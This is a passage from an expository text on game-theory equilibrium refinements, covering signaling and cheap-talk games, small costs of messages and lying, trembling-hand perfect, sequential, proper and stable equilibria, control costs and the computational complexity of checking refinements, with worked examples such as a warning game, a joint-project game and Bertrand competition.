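This depends on treating a tie as a possible reason to send the message, as the formal definition in Wolitzky's *Signaling Games* (2024) does. Rasmusen's verbal version excludes any type who "could not benefit" from the message, which would exclude the safe type even at c = 0. But this stricter reading wouldn't remove the uninformative outcome, because the coin-toss equilibrium produces it using every message. More generally, any equilibrium outcome of a cheap-talk game can arise with every message in use (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008, *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*), so restrictions on off-path beliefs cannot rule out any equilibrium outcome.

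Rasmusen's own example has the same structure. Ten per cent of students would love an economics PhD and ninety per cent would hate it, and the university can't tell them apart. Applying costs a student 1. If the university admits a student who loves economics, both get 20, and if it admits one who hates it, both get −10. In one equilibrium nobody applies, because the university would assume that an applicant hates economics with probability 0.9 and reject her. But a student who hates economics would lose at least 1 by applying, so under the intuitive criterion the university must conclude that any applicant loves it. The university would then admit her, so the equilibrium fails. If applying were free, a student who hates economics would lose nothing by applying and being rejected, so the equilibrium would pass under the weak-inequality definition.

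Rasmusen also suggests changing the model so that the surprise sometimes happens, for example by adding a few students who love economics and enjoy writing applications. In the warning game, we could add a few senders who warn whenever there is danger. The receiver would then leave after a warning, and every sender in danger would warn. Adding a few senders who warn whether or not there is danger would not have this effect, because their warnings would carry no information.

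The reversed equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion with or without a cost, because it uses both messages and so has no off-path beliefs. It is also strict if c is between 0 and 1. The payoffs allow silence to mean danger, though few people would expect it to, because "warn" and "silent" are only labels for a costly action and a free one. If c is above 1/9, the sender would do better on average in the silent equilibrium, but she can't change the receiver's interpretation on her own.

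### Can the receiver trust the inference?

The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised the best-known objection to this kind of reasoning. Zeng illustrates it with a model of education. Workers have productivity 1 or 2, employers pay each worker her expected productivity, and m units of education cost a worker m divided by her productivity. Education has no other effect.

Suppose only 1% of workers have low productivity. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.99. A low-productivity worker could not gain by getting 0.015 units of education, since even a wage of 2 would leave her with 1.985. A high-productivity worker who did so would end up with 1.9925 if employers recognised her, so the equilibrium without education fails the intuitive criterion. In the only equilibrium that passes, high-productivity workers get a full unit of education and end up with 1.5, while the others end up with 1,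 so everyone is worse off than in the equilibrium without education.

Stiglitz objects that the argument changes the meaning of one message but not the other. If 0.015 units of education proved high productivity, every high-productivity worker would get it. Employers would then take a lack of education as a sign of low productivity and pay 1. Low-productivity workers would also get 0.015 units, since a payoff of 1.985 is more than 1, and the education would no longer prove high productivity.

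The objection is weak in the warning game. If everyone in danger warned, the receiver would learn that silence means safety and would still stay after silence. The safe type would still get 1 and have no reason to warn. Here the criterion's inference leads to the informative equilibrium, where the inference is correct.

Other researchers have looked for foundations that avoid the objection. Fudenberg and He (2017) treat unexpected messages as rare experiments by inexperienced senders, so receivers sometimes see them and learn what they mean. In the warning game, a newcomer in danger might gain from trying a warning, while one who is safe would only lose c.

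Zeng instead compares whole equilibria. Roughly, one equilibrium is more persuasive than another if the types who send some message in it would rather be in that equilibrium, or would come to prefer it once others had switched. Both the informative and the reversed equilibrium are more persuasive than the silent one. But if c is above 0, each is also more persuasive than the other, because safe types are silent in the informative equilibrium, danger types are silent in the reversed one, and each group prefers the equilibrium in which it avoids the cost.

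### A cost that nobody pays

Players can draw the same kind of inference about another player's plans. In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) study a game in which two players choose at the same time. Players 1 and 2 get 5 and 1 if they coordinate on player 1's favourite outcome, 1 and 5 if they coordinate on player 2's favourite, and nothing otherwise. Before they choose, player 1 can publicly destroy 2 units of her own payoff.

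If player 1 destroyed 2 units and then played for player 2's favourite, she would get at most −1, and she could do better by keeping the units. Player 2 should therefore take the sacrifice as a sign that player 1 will play for her own favourite, so making it guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3. If player 1 does not make the sacrifice, player 2 should still expect her to play for her own favourite, since player 2's favourite would give her only 1, less than the 3 she could have had. Player 1 then gets 5 without destroying anything.

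Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that this works whenever a player has a unique best outcome that is also a strict equilibrium and can destroy payoff in small enough units. They solve the game by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. They also show that the result is fragile, because if both players can destroy payoff, one after the other, the last to have the option gets her favourite outcome. They contrast this with signals about private information, which don't lose their effect in this way.

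### What survives as the cost goes to zero

A vanishing cost can't create new equilibria. Suppose σ(c) is a Nash equilibrium of a finite game in which one action costs c, and that σ(c) approaches a combination of strategies σ as c goes to 0. Let u be a player's payoff without the cost, and let s be any other strategy she could use.

In the game with the cost, she can't gain by switching to s. The cost lowers any payoff by at most c, so without the cost she could gain at most c by switching:

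u(σ(c)) ≥ u(s against the others in σ(c)) − c.

Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities in the players' strategies, so as c goes to 0, the inequality becomes u(σ) ≥ u(s against the others in σ). This holds for every player and every s, so σ is a Nash equilibrium of the game without the cost.

The same is true of sequential equilibrium. The argument above applies at each information set, with the player's beliefs included in the limit. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning they are limits of beliefs derived by Bayes' rule from strategies that use every action. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, describe the set of consistent beliefs and strategies as a closure, so it contains all its limits. This condition doesn't depend on payoffs, so the set is the same for every c.

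As the cost shrinks to zero, the equilibria therefore converge to ones that already exist at c = 0. The warning game has infinitely many equilibria at c = 0, and the four positive-cost equilibria in the table converge to four of them. The partly reversed equilibrium converges to an uninformative one in which the sender uses both messages and the receiver always stays. The coin-toss equilibrium is not the limit of any equilibrium with a positive cost.

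The result does not carry over to every refinement. A rule that accepts only equilibria in admissible strategies would accept (Skip, Skip) at every positive cost of joining, since the equilibrium is then strict, but reject it at a cost of zero. More generally, *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* attributes to Kreps and Wilson the finding that Selten's perfect equilibria differ from sequential equilibria only at payoffs where the limit property fails for the perfect ones.

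The type of cost also matters, as it did with standing costs in the entry game. Dilmé (2026), in *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games*, proves that every Nash equilibrium in a large class of games is the limit of equilibria of nearby finite games, if we can choose the small payoff changes to suit that equilibrium.

For games with infinitely many strategies, *Topological upper limits of mixed Nash equilibria* gives the limit result when payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are compact, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, shows what can happen without bounds. A sender reports a number to a receiver and pays a cost that grows with the distance between the report and a private reference point, such as the output of her own valuation model. If the cost is zero, this is cheap talk and she can't reveal everything.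 But as the cost goes to zero, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to full revelation.

Suppose the state is normally distributed with variance 1, the reference point is the state plus independent noise with variance 1, and the sender wants the receiver's action to be 0.1 above the state. A report costs c/2 times its squared distance from the reference point. Bertomeu's formulas then imply that if c = 1, the receiver's remaining uncertainty has a variance of about 0.28 and the sender exaggerates by about 0.06 on average. If c = 0.01, the variance is about 0.0001, the average exaggeration is 9.9, and the sender's total cost is about 0.5, up from about 0.05. As c goes to 0, her reports grow without limit, so her strategies do not converge to any strategy she could use at c = 0.

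### Small costs of lying

The cost of a warning is the same in both states, but a cost of lying depends on what the sender knows. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik treats this dependence as the important difference between lying costs and destroying money. Chen and colleagues studied small lying costs in the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982.

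In a common version of the model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants his action to equal the state, while the sender wants it to be slightly higher, say by 0.1. Each loses the square of the distance between the receiver's action and the one they want. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing and chooses 0.5. With a bias of 0.1 there is one other outcome, in which the sender reveals only whether the state is below or above 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 or 0.65. At a state of 0.3 the sender wants 0.4, which is equally far from both actions.

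Economists usually assume that the more informative equilibrium occurs. Chen and colleagues try to justify this assumption with a condition called "no incentive to separate". It requires the sender with the lowest state to do at least as well in equilibrium as she would if the receiver knew her state. In the example, this sender wants an action of 0.1, and the receiver would choose 0 if he knew her state. Babbling fails the condition because it gives her an action of 0.5, which is farther from 0.1 than 0 is. The more informative equilibrium passes because it gives her an action of 0.15, which is closer.

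They then add a small cost of lying, equal to k times a measure of how far the sender's message is from the truth. They consider only monotone equilibria, in which higher states lead to weakly higher messages and higher messages lead to weakly higher actions. As k goes to 0, every limit of such equilibria satisfies the condition.

In the example, we can check directly that babbling does not survive:

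- Suppose all senders send the same message m, and the receiver chooses 0.5 in response.
- If m is above 0, the sender with state 0 can send 0 instead. She no longer pays for lying, and the action will be between 0 and 0.5. All of these are at least as good for her as 0.5.
- If m is 0, the sender with state 1 can send 1 instead. She also stops paying for lying, and the action will be between 0.5 and 1. She wants 1.1, so she is at least as well off.

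In either case somebody deviates, so babbling is not a monotone equilibrium for any positive k.

Under a regularity condition that this version of the model satisfies, Chen and colleagues prove that only the most informative equilibrium satisfies their condition. In other cases, several equilibria can satisfy it. For example, if there are only three equally likely states, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the bias is again 0.1, babbling fails their condition, but full revelation satisfies it, and so does an equilibrium in which the sender reveals only whether the state is 0.

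The restriction to monotone equilibria is important, as the warning game shows. Chen and colleagues say they don't know in general whether limits of other equilibria could violate the condition. Suppose warnings are free but a false message, meaning a warning in safety or silence in danger, costs k. The silent equilibrium disappears, because a sender whom the receiver ignores would rather tell the truth, and the receiver should then listen. If we assume that the receiver is at least as likely to leave after a warning as after silence, only the informative equilibrium is left. Without this assumption, the reversed equilibrium also survives whenever k is below 1, because a sender who follows the reversed convention gets 1 − k, while one who tells the truth gets 0 because the receiver misunderstands her.

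Chen and colleagues get the same selection by instead assuming a small chance that the sender is always honest and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. This also requires monotone strategies. If strategies don't have to be monotone, then in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game is a limit of equilibria as these chances go to zero.

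In *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) select an equilibrium without adding a cost. They require players to use monotone strategies and repeatedly delete dominated ones, and under a standard regularity condition only one equilibrium survives. In the warning game with free messages, if the receiver is never more likely to leave after silence than after a warning, warning is weakly dominant in danger and silence is weakly dominant in safety. The receiver should then leave after a warning and stay after silence.

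### Small changes in what the sender wants

We can also change how the sender values the receiver's actions and leave all messages free. Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2024) do this in *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* for games where the sender's preferences don't depend on the state. They ask which equilibria survive if her preferences depend on it slightly.

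In one of their examples there are two equally likely states, and the receiver chooses 0, 1 or 2. The sender's payoff is the number the receiver chooses. The receiver gets 3 from choosing 0 in either state, 4 from choosing 1 in the first state, 4 from choosing 2 in the second state, and nothing otherwise. When the sender's preferences are exactly the same in both states, the sender can get any average payoff from 0 to 1 in equilibrium, but only 0 and 1 are robust.

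The payoffs in between are possible only if the receiver is unsure of the state after both messages, so the sender must be indifferent between the messages in both states. Almost any small change in her preferences breaks her indifference in one of the states, and the receiver can't restore it in both by changing how he randomises.

For a payoff of 1, the sender needs to be indifferent in only one state. In the second state she always sends message B. In the first, she sends message A two thirds of the time and B otherwise. After A, the receiver knows the state is the first and chooses 1. After B, he thinks the second state has probability 3/4, which makes him indifferent between 0 and 2, and he chooses each half the time. If the sender's preferences change a little, the receiver can change these proportions to make her indifferent again in the first state. In the second state she only has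 to prefer B, which she does for many small changes but not all.

Steg and colleagues prove that in every such game with two states and finitely many actions, some robust equilibrium gives the sender her highest equilibrium payoff. They call an equilibrium robust if it survives for some range of payoffs arbitrarily close to the original ones. If it had to survive every small change to the payoffs, the sender could get only payoffs that are also possible without communication.

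Babbling passes even the stricter test. If the receiver ignores all messages and they are all free, the sender is indifferent between them, however she values his actions. The coin-toss equilibrium of the warning game therefore survives any change in how much she values those actions, but any positive cost of warning eliminates it.

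## Trembles compared with costs

A small cost changes a player's payoff from an action. Selten's 1975 test instead leaves payoffs unchanged and assumes that players sometimes make mistakes, or trembles. As van Damme (1991) explains in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, each player has a small chance of "momentary insanity" at each information set, and may then take any available action. Mistakes are independent of one another. Selten keeps the equilibria that the players' choices approach as the probability of mistakes shrinks to zero.

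### Perfect equilibrium

Take a game with finitely many actions in which everyone moves at once. A strategy is fully mixed if it gives every action a positive probability. A combination of strategies σ is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, or perfect equilibrium for short, if there is a sequence of fully mixed combinations σ¹, σ², σ³, … such that

- the sequence converges to σ, and
- for every k, each player's strategy in σ is a best response to the others' strategies in σᵏ.

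In the joint-project game, suppose player 2 intends to skip but joins by mistake with probability ε > 0. Player 1 then gets ε from Join and 0 from Skip. Skip is never a best response to a fully mixed strategy, so (Skip, Skip) is not perfect. If player 2 intends to join but skips by mistake with probability ε, Join gives 1 − ε and Skip gives 0, so (Join, Join) is perfect.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. The definition is quite permissive, because an equilibrium only has to survive one sequence of trembles. It can be perfect even if many other small mistakes would upset it.

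### Two players and three

In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. The easy half, that a perfect equilibrium uses no weakly dominated strategy, holds for any number of players. If S weakly dominates D, then S is never worse than D and is strictly better against some choice of the opponents. Trembling opponents make every choice with positive probability, so S does strictly better than D against them, and D is never a best response.

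For the other half, suppose player 1's equilibrium strategy is not weakly dominated. By a standard result, it is then a best response to some fully mixed strategy τ of player 2. It is also a best response to player 2's equilibrium strategy, and expected payoffs are linear in probabilities, so it remains a best response when player 2 uses the equilibrium strategy with probability 1 − ε and τ with probability ε. Letting ε go to zero gives the sequence we need.

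When a player randomises, we have to check the whole mixture for weak dominance. *A general definition of perfect equilibrium* (Flesch, Kops and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each player has three actions. Against the opponent's three actions, the first gives payoffs of 4, 0 and 0, the second 0, 4 and 0, and the third 2, 2 and 1. Neither of the first two is weakly dominated, but tossing a coin between them gives 2, 2 and 0 on average, which the third action weakly dominates. Both players tossing that coin is a Nash equilibrium but not a perfect equilibrium.

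With three or more players, admissibility is still necessary for trembling-hand perfection but no longer sufficient. Suppose a manager expects reports from two colleagues, each of whom strictly prefers to send hers, and chooses between two back-up plans. Both plans give her 1 if both reports arrive. If exactly one is missing, plan A gives 1 and plan B gives 0. If both are missing, A gives 0 and B gives 1. B is admissible because it is better when both reports are missing, and it is part of a Nash equilibrium because both plans give 1 when both colleagues send their reports as intended.

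If each colleague forgets with probability ε, exactly one report is missing with probability 2ε(1 − ε) and both are missing with probability ε². Plan A is therefore better for any small trembles, equal or not, and the equilibrium with plan B is not perfect.

This conclusion depends on the trembles being independent. If the most likely mishap were a server failure that stopped both reports, B would be the sensible plan. Opponents' mistakes can't be correlated in a two-player game, because each player has only one opponent. Van Damme points out that allowing correlated trembles typically eliminates fewer equilibria.

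### Expectations and payoffs

A tremble changes what a player expects the others to do, while a cost changes her payoffs. A tremble can therefore break a tie only if the tied actions give different payoffs against some move that the others might make by mistake. In the joint-project game they do, and Join is the better choice under every tremble because it is never worse than Skip. The analyst therefore doesn't have to choose between trembles, but she does have to choose which action is costly, and the answer depends on that choice.

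In the entry game with equal payoffs, both (Out, Fight) and (In, Accommodate) are perfect, so trembles don't rule out either one. After entry the incumbent gets 1 from either Fight or Accommodate, however often either firm makes mistakes, so Fight is always a best response. Staying Out is best for the entrant as long as the incumbent rarely accommodates by mistake.

| Equilibrium | Trembles | A small cost |
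|---|---|---|
| (Skip, Skip) | Any tremble eliminates it | On Skip: eliminates it. On Join: makes it strict |
| (Out, Fight), equal payoffs after entry | No small tremble eliminates it | On fighting: subgame perfection eliminates it. On accommodating: it is the only subgame perfect equilibrium |
| Coin toss in the free warning game | It survives if the receiver slips equally often after both messages | On warning: eliminates it |

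We can also rewrite a tremble as a change in payoffs. Suppose each player in the joint-project game does the opposite of what she intends with probability ε. If one intends to join and the other to skip, the project succeeds with probability ε(1 − ε), which is also each player's expected payoff. If both intend to skip, each expects only ε². Intending to join is strictly better in both columns of the table for any ε below one half.

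Trembles cannot reproduce every small action cost. A cost on Join makes a lone joiner worse off than if she had skipped, and no tremble in this game can do that. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, make the general point that strategy perturbations correspond to a much smaller class of payoff perturbations. This is why trembles can rule out equilibria that a well-chosen cost would support.

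### Perturbing payoffs and strategies together

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduced sequential equilibrium and also described it without mentioning beliefs. A combination of strategies is a sequential equilibrium exactly when it is the limit of Nash equilibria in a sequence of games where players tremble and payoffs differ slightly from the original ones, with both disturbances shrinking to zero.

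This explains why (Skip, Skip) is sequential but not perfect. Suppose each player joins by mistake with probability ε, and joining costs 2ε. A player who joins on purpose gets ε − 2ε = −ε on average, so she prefers to skip. Skipping whenever possible is therefore an equilibrium of the perturbed game. As ε goes to zero, the cost and the mistakes disappear, and the players' strategies converge to (Skip, Skip). Perfect equilibrium allows the trembles but not the cost. Without the cost, joining on purpose gives ε on average, which is more than the 0 she gets from skipping.

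Dilmé (2025) argues in *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* that this description makes sequential equilibrium plausible, because small mistakes and small payoff differences are likely in practice and hard for an outside observer to detect. By this reasoning, an observer who saw two people skip could not rule out that joining had a tiny cost.

Every perfect equilibrium is sequential. According to *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*, Kreps and Wilson also showed that for almost all payoffs, almost all sequential equilibria are perfect. Lawrence Blume and William Zame strengthened this in 1994 by proving that for almost all payoffs, the sets of perfect and sequential equilibria are the same.

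In the joint-project game, sequential and perfect equilibrium differ on (Skip, Skip) only if the payoff from joining alone is exactly 0, which ties with skipping. If that payoff is positive, (Skip, Skip) is not a Nash equilibrium, and if it is negative, (Skip, Skip) is strict and therefore both sequential and perfect. If we draw the payoff at random from an interval around 0, an exact tie has probability zero.

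These theorems vary the payoff at each end point of the game separately, so they are of little use for elections and other games in which the rules create payoff ties. Harsanyi's theorem on regular equilibria has the same limitation.

### Mistakes in one move or in a whole plan

In a game with several moves, a player could make a mistake at a single move or follow a strange plan from the start. Dilmé uses a game of Philip Reny's to show the difference. Player 1 can stop the game, giving both players a payoff of 2, or continue. Player 2 can then stop, giving both a payoff of 1, or continue. If both have continued, player 1 chooses whether both get 3 or both get 0.

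The only subgame perfect equilibrium is for both players to continue and for player 1 then to choose 3. Independent trembles at each move lead to the same equilibrium, because a player 2 who unexpectedly gets the move still thinks that player 1 will choose well at the end. But suppose the trembles are over whole plans, so that there is a small chance that player 1 is irrational and follows a fixed plan, most likely to continue and then choose 0. If a rational player 1 would stop at once, player 2 can infer that a player 1 who continues is probably irrational. She therefore stops and takes 1, so a rational player 1 does better to stop first and take 2. This makes stopping at once an equilibrium, although independent trembles at each move rule it out.

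Trembles over moves have a different drawback, because they allow a perfect equilibrium to include a weakly dominated strategy. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier 2019) describes a game in which player 1 either makes an easy choice herself or hands it to player 2. Both players get 1 if the choice is right and 0 otherwise. Keeping the choice and getting it right weakly dominates handing it over. But if player 1 thinks she is more likely than player 2 to make a mistake, she should hand it over, and doing so is part of a perfect equilibrium with these trembles.

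The result about weakly dominated strategies therefore applies to trembles over whole strategies. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) avoids this problem because each player allows for the others' future mistakes but not her own.

### Surviving some perturbations or all of them

Perfect and sequential equilibria need to survive only one sequence of perturbations, which the analyst can choose to suit the equilibrium. Some concepts require more. In 1962 Wen-tsün Wu and Jia-he Jiang defined an equilibrium as essential if every game with nearby payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. In 1981 Akira Okada defined a strictly perfect equilibrium as one that survives every sequence of small trembles.

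Some games have no equilibrium of either kind. Suppose a shop expects a delivery on Monday. The supplier strictly prefers Monday but might come on Sunday or Tuesday by mistake, and the shop can pay someone to cover one of those two days. The shop gets 1 if it can receive the delivery and 0 if it can't. Covering Sunday and covering Tuesday are both perfect equilibrium strategies, but neither is strictly perfect, because the better day to cover depends on which mistake is more likely.

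Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens responded in 1986 by applying the test to sets of equilibria. A set passes if every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member of the set. A stable set is a minimal closed set that passes for all trembles. In the delivery game, the two equilibria together form a stable set because one of the two plans is best whichever mistake is more likely. A hyperstable set is a minimal closed set that passes for all payoff perturbations, including those of equivalent games in which players have duplicate strategies.

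| What changes | Must survive some perturbation | One equilibrium must survive all | A set must survive all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies | Perfect | Strictly perfect | Stable |
| Payoffs | Any Nash equilibrium | Essential | Hyperstable |
| Both | Sequential | – | – |

The entry is "any Nash equilibrium" because surviving some payoff perturbation is a weak requirement, which every Nash equilibrium meets when the perturbation is zero. (Join, Join) passes every test in the table. It is strict, so a player who switches loses more than any small enough perturbation could give her.

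The two rows can give different results. With equal payoffs after entry, (Out, Fight) is strictly perfect, because no small mistake gives the incumbent a reason to accommodate or the entrant a reason to enter. But it is not essential, because a small standing cost of being ready to fight makes (In, Accommodate) the only equilibrium. A small standing cost of being ready to accommodate instead makes (Out, Fight) the only equilibrium, so no equilibrium of this game is essential.

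Kohlberg and Mertens were not satisfied with either of their concepts. Hyperstable sets can contain equilibria in weakly dominated strategies, and a stable set may contain no subgame perfect equilibrium. Mertens later revised the definition of stability to fix the second problem.

### Which mistakes are more likely?

Perfect equilibrium places no limits on which mistakes are likely, and this can bring a bad equilibrium back. Adding a third action, Disrupt, to the joint-project game illustrates the problem, which Roger Myerson pointed out in 1978. The table shows the payoffs, which are the same for both players.

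| | Other joins | Other skips | Other disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| **Skip** | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| **Disrupt** | −9 | −7 | −10 |

Disrupt is strictly dominated, so nobody would choose it deliberately. But suppose both players intend to skip, and each joins by mistake with probability a and disrupts by mistake with probability b. Join then gives a − 9b and Skip gives −7b, so Skip is better if b is more than half of a. This holds when the two mistakes are equally likely, so (Skip, Skip) is a perfect equilibrium, which it would not be without Disrupt.

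Myerson argued that players try harder to avoid mistakes that lower their payoff more, so these mistakes should be much rarer. In an ε-proper equilibrium, every strategy is fully mixed, and if one action gives a lower payoff than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε goes to zero. When the other player nearly always skips, Disrupt gives about −7 and Join about 0, so the probability b of Disrupt can be at most ε times the probability a of Join. Join is then better than Skip, so (Skip, Skip) is not proper.

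Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is perfect. Van Damme emphasises that a proper equilibrium of a game written as a table leads to the same outcome as some sequential equilibrium in every sequential game with that table. We can therefore find a sequential equilibrium outcome without knowing the order of moves.

### Paying to avoid mistakes

Myerson assumed that players make a mistake less often when it lowers their payoff more, but he didn't derive this from their choices. Van Damme (1987), in *Control Costs*, studies games in which a player can make mistakes less likely, but the extra control has a cost that is subtracted from her payoff.

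We can work out what this does in the original joint-project game if the cost is logarithmic. Suppose a player who joins with probability x, when her partner joins with probability q, gets

xq + δ(ln x + ln(1 − x)),

where δ > 0 is small. The logarithms go to minus infinity as x approaches 0 or 1, so perfect control is infinitely expensive. The best x satisfies

δ/(1 − x) = q + δ/x.

Since q is positive, the left side is larger than δ/x, so x is above one half. The same argument applies to the partner, so q is also above one half, and therefore 1 − x is less than 2δ. As the control cost δ approaches zero, both players almost always join, and no equilibrium is close to (Skip, Skip).

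Control costs are a payoff perturbation, but they have the opposite effect on (Skip, Skip) from a cost of joining. A cost of joining rewards a player for never joining, while a control cost penalizes a player for ruling out joining entirely, so each player has to allow for the chance that the other will join.

The form of the control cost determines whether mistakes with larger losses are much rarer than mistakes with smaller ones. With a logarithmic cost, an action that is worse than the best one by a fixed loss L has a probability of about δ/L. A mistake that loses twice as much is then about half as likely, and this ratio doesn't shrink as δ does, so Myerson's condition doesn't hold. But if the cost is δ times the sum of x ln x over the actions, probabilities are proportional to e^(u/δ), where u is an action's payoff. The ratio then goes to zero as δ shrinks, as Myerson assumed. Van Damme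 (1991), in the later edition of *Control Costs*, notes a close relation to Robert Rosenthal's 1989 theory of boundedly rational behaviour.

### Deriving stability from axioms

Another way to justify a refinement is to start from principles and see which equilibria satisfy them. Govindan and Wilson do this for games with any finite number of players. They consider rules that select sets of equilibria, and impose three conditions:

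- Every selected set must contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which captures backward induction.
- Adding strategically irrelevant dominated strategies to the game must not change the selection.
- Adding strategically irrelevant players must not change it either.

For almost all payoffs, any rule that meets these conditions selects only outcomes that are stable in Mertens's revised sense. If the last two conditions are stronger, so that more additions count as irrelevant, the rule must select outcomes that survive all payoff perturbations. None of the conditions requires an equilibrium to survive every small change, so Govindan and Wilson derive this robustness rather than assume it.

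An example from Kohlberg and Mertens shows why the definition of "irrelevant" matters. Player 1 has only one action, and player 2 gets 2 from either Left or Right, so any choice by player 2 is reasonable. If we add a strictly dominated action for player 1, against which player 2 gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, then Left weakly dominates Right, even though player 1 will never use the new action. Govindan and Wilson identify two responses. We can drop the admissibility requirement, which leads to essential outcomes, or treat fewer added strategies as irrelevant, which leads to stable outcomes.

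The theorem covers almost all payoffs, but not every tie, so it doesn't settle the joint-project game, where (Skip, Skip) is an equilibrium only because of a tie.

### How hard is it to check?

In a two-player game, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when none of its strategies is weakly dominated, and we can check this quickly with linear programming. With three players, we have to find independent trembles that support all the strategies at once. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, prove that this is NP-hard even if the players have identical payoffs and nobody randomises.

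Finding a perfect equilibrium can still be easy. For example, if three players have identical payoffs and we have the complete payoff table, we can add small trembles and pick the combination with the highest payoff. Judging whether a given equilibrium is perfect is harder.

Anagnostides and colleagues report that finding a refined equilibrium is generally about as hard as finding any Nash equilibrium. Fast methods exist for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but none is known for two-player games in general. The new paper extends the comparison to potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by switching. In these games, finding a perfect or proper equilibrium in which no player randomises is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of that kind. However, if players take turns switching to their best responses, in some games they can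 quickly reach a Nash equilibrium but need exponentially many steps to reach a perfect one, and in other games the reverse is true.

Replacing vanishing trembles with a small fixed tremble is also risky. In some three-player games with identical payoffs, an equilibrium with trembles as small as 1/2^(2ⁿ), where n grows with the size of the game, can still be a fixed distance from every perfect equilibrium. Solving a large game with a tremble of 0.001 therefore doesn't show which equilibria are perfect.

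### Should we discard every weakly dominated equilibrium?

The rule works well in an auction from He, Sun and Xu's *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2026). Bidder 1 values an object at between 0 and 5, and bidder 2 at between 7 and 8. Both bid whole numbers from 0 to 8, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. In one equilibrium, bidder 1 always bids 5 and bidder 2 always bids 6. Bidder 1 never wins, so she pays nothing, but her bid forces bidder 2 to pay 6. Bidding 0 weakly dominates bidding 5 for bidder 1, because she can never profit from winning at 5. If there is any chance that bidder 2 will bid 0 by mistake, bidder 1 strictly prefers 0 to 5.

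In price competition, the same rule would eliminate the only equilibrium. Suppose, as in the model economists call Bertrand competition, that two firms can each make a product at a cost of 1, and a buyer will pay up to 2 for one unit. The buyer chooses the cheaper firm, or tosses a coin if the prices are equal. In the only equilibrium, both firms charge 1. If the lower price were above 1, the other firm could gain by undercutting it slightly.

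A firm that charges 1 makes no profit, no matter what its rival does. If it charged 1.50, it could never lose money and would make 0.50 whenever its rival charged more. Charging 1 is therefore weakly dominated. But in the only equilibrium both firms charge 1, so ruling out weakly dominated strategies leaves no prediction.

The reason is that prices can vary continuously. If firms must charge whole cents, both charging 1.01 is a strict equilibrium. Each makes 0.005 on average, and would make nothing by charging 1.00 or anything above 1.01. Both charging 1.02 is also an equilibrium, though not a strict one, because undercutting to 1.01 gives the same 0.01. If we repeatedly delete weakly dominated prices, only 1.01 remains. With tenths of a cent, only 1.001 remains, and as the unit shrinks the price converges to 1. The weakly dominated equilibrium is the limit of strict ones, which is a good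 reason to keep it. We can't defend (Skip, Skip) this way, because the joint-project game is already finite and has a better equilibrium.

The problem also depends on the firms knowing each other's costs. He and colleagues prove that if each firm has private information spread over a continuous range, price competition has perfect equilibria in which prices consistently rise or fall with that information. They also construct a game that meets the standard conditions for such monotone equilibria but has none in admissible strategies.

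### Games with infinitely many actions

Flesch and colleagues give a starker example. Two players each choose a positive whole number or infinity. A player who chooses exactly one more than her opponent gets 1 divided by her own number, and otherwise she gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose infinity. Infinity always gives 0, so every whole number from 2 upwards weakly dominates it.

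They therefore replace "undominated" with "limit undominated", which requires only that a strategy be a limit of undominated strategies. Infinity meets this condition in their game, and so does a price of 1 in Bertrand competition, because every price slightly above 1 is undominated. They prove that in a large class of infinite games, every perfect equilibrium is limit undominated.

Perfect equilibrium needed a new definition for games in which players can choose any number between 0 and 1. With finitely many actions, a trembling player takes each action with positive probability, but no strategy can do that for every number in an interval. In 1995 Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe instead required trembles to give positive probability to every interval of actions, however short. Flesch and colleagues show what this definition can miss when payoffs jump, a case it was not designed for.

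In a continuous version of the joint-project game, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. Both get 1 if both choose exactly 1, and otherwise both get 0. If the players choose at random from the interval, each chooses exactly 1 with probability zero, so neither can gain by switching. This is a perfect equilibrium under the 1995 definition. Under the new definition, the trembles must eventually include every set of actions that some strategy could play with positive probability, including the single number 1. Choosing 1 is then the only best response, so both players choose 1 in the only perfect equilibrium. For finite games, the new definition agrees with Selten's.

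*Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) had already extended sequential equilibrium to infinite games with several moves by using almost optimal strategies.

*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) allows strategies that are "finitely additive" probabilities, which can give every single number a probability of zero and still add up to one over an infinite set. With these strategies, every game with bounded payoffs has a Nash equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are limits of equilibria that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies in finite versions of the game. These limits give no probability to strategies that such deletion would remove. In Bertrand competition, a firm could use a finitely additive strategy to set a price that is certain to be above 1 and, for any particular price above 1, certain to be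 below it. If both firms do this, they are in equilibrium and neither charges the weakly dominated price of 1.

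## Costs and trembles together: paying to see a rival's move

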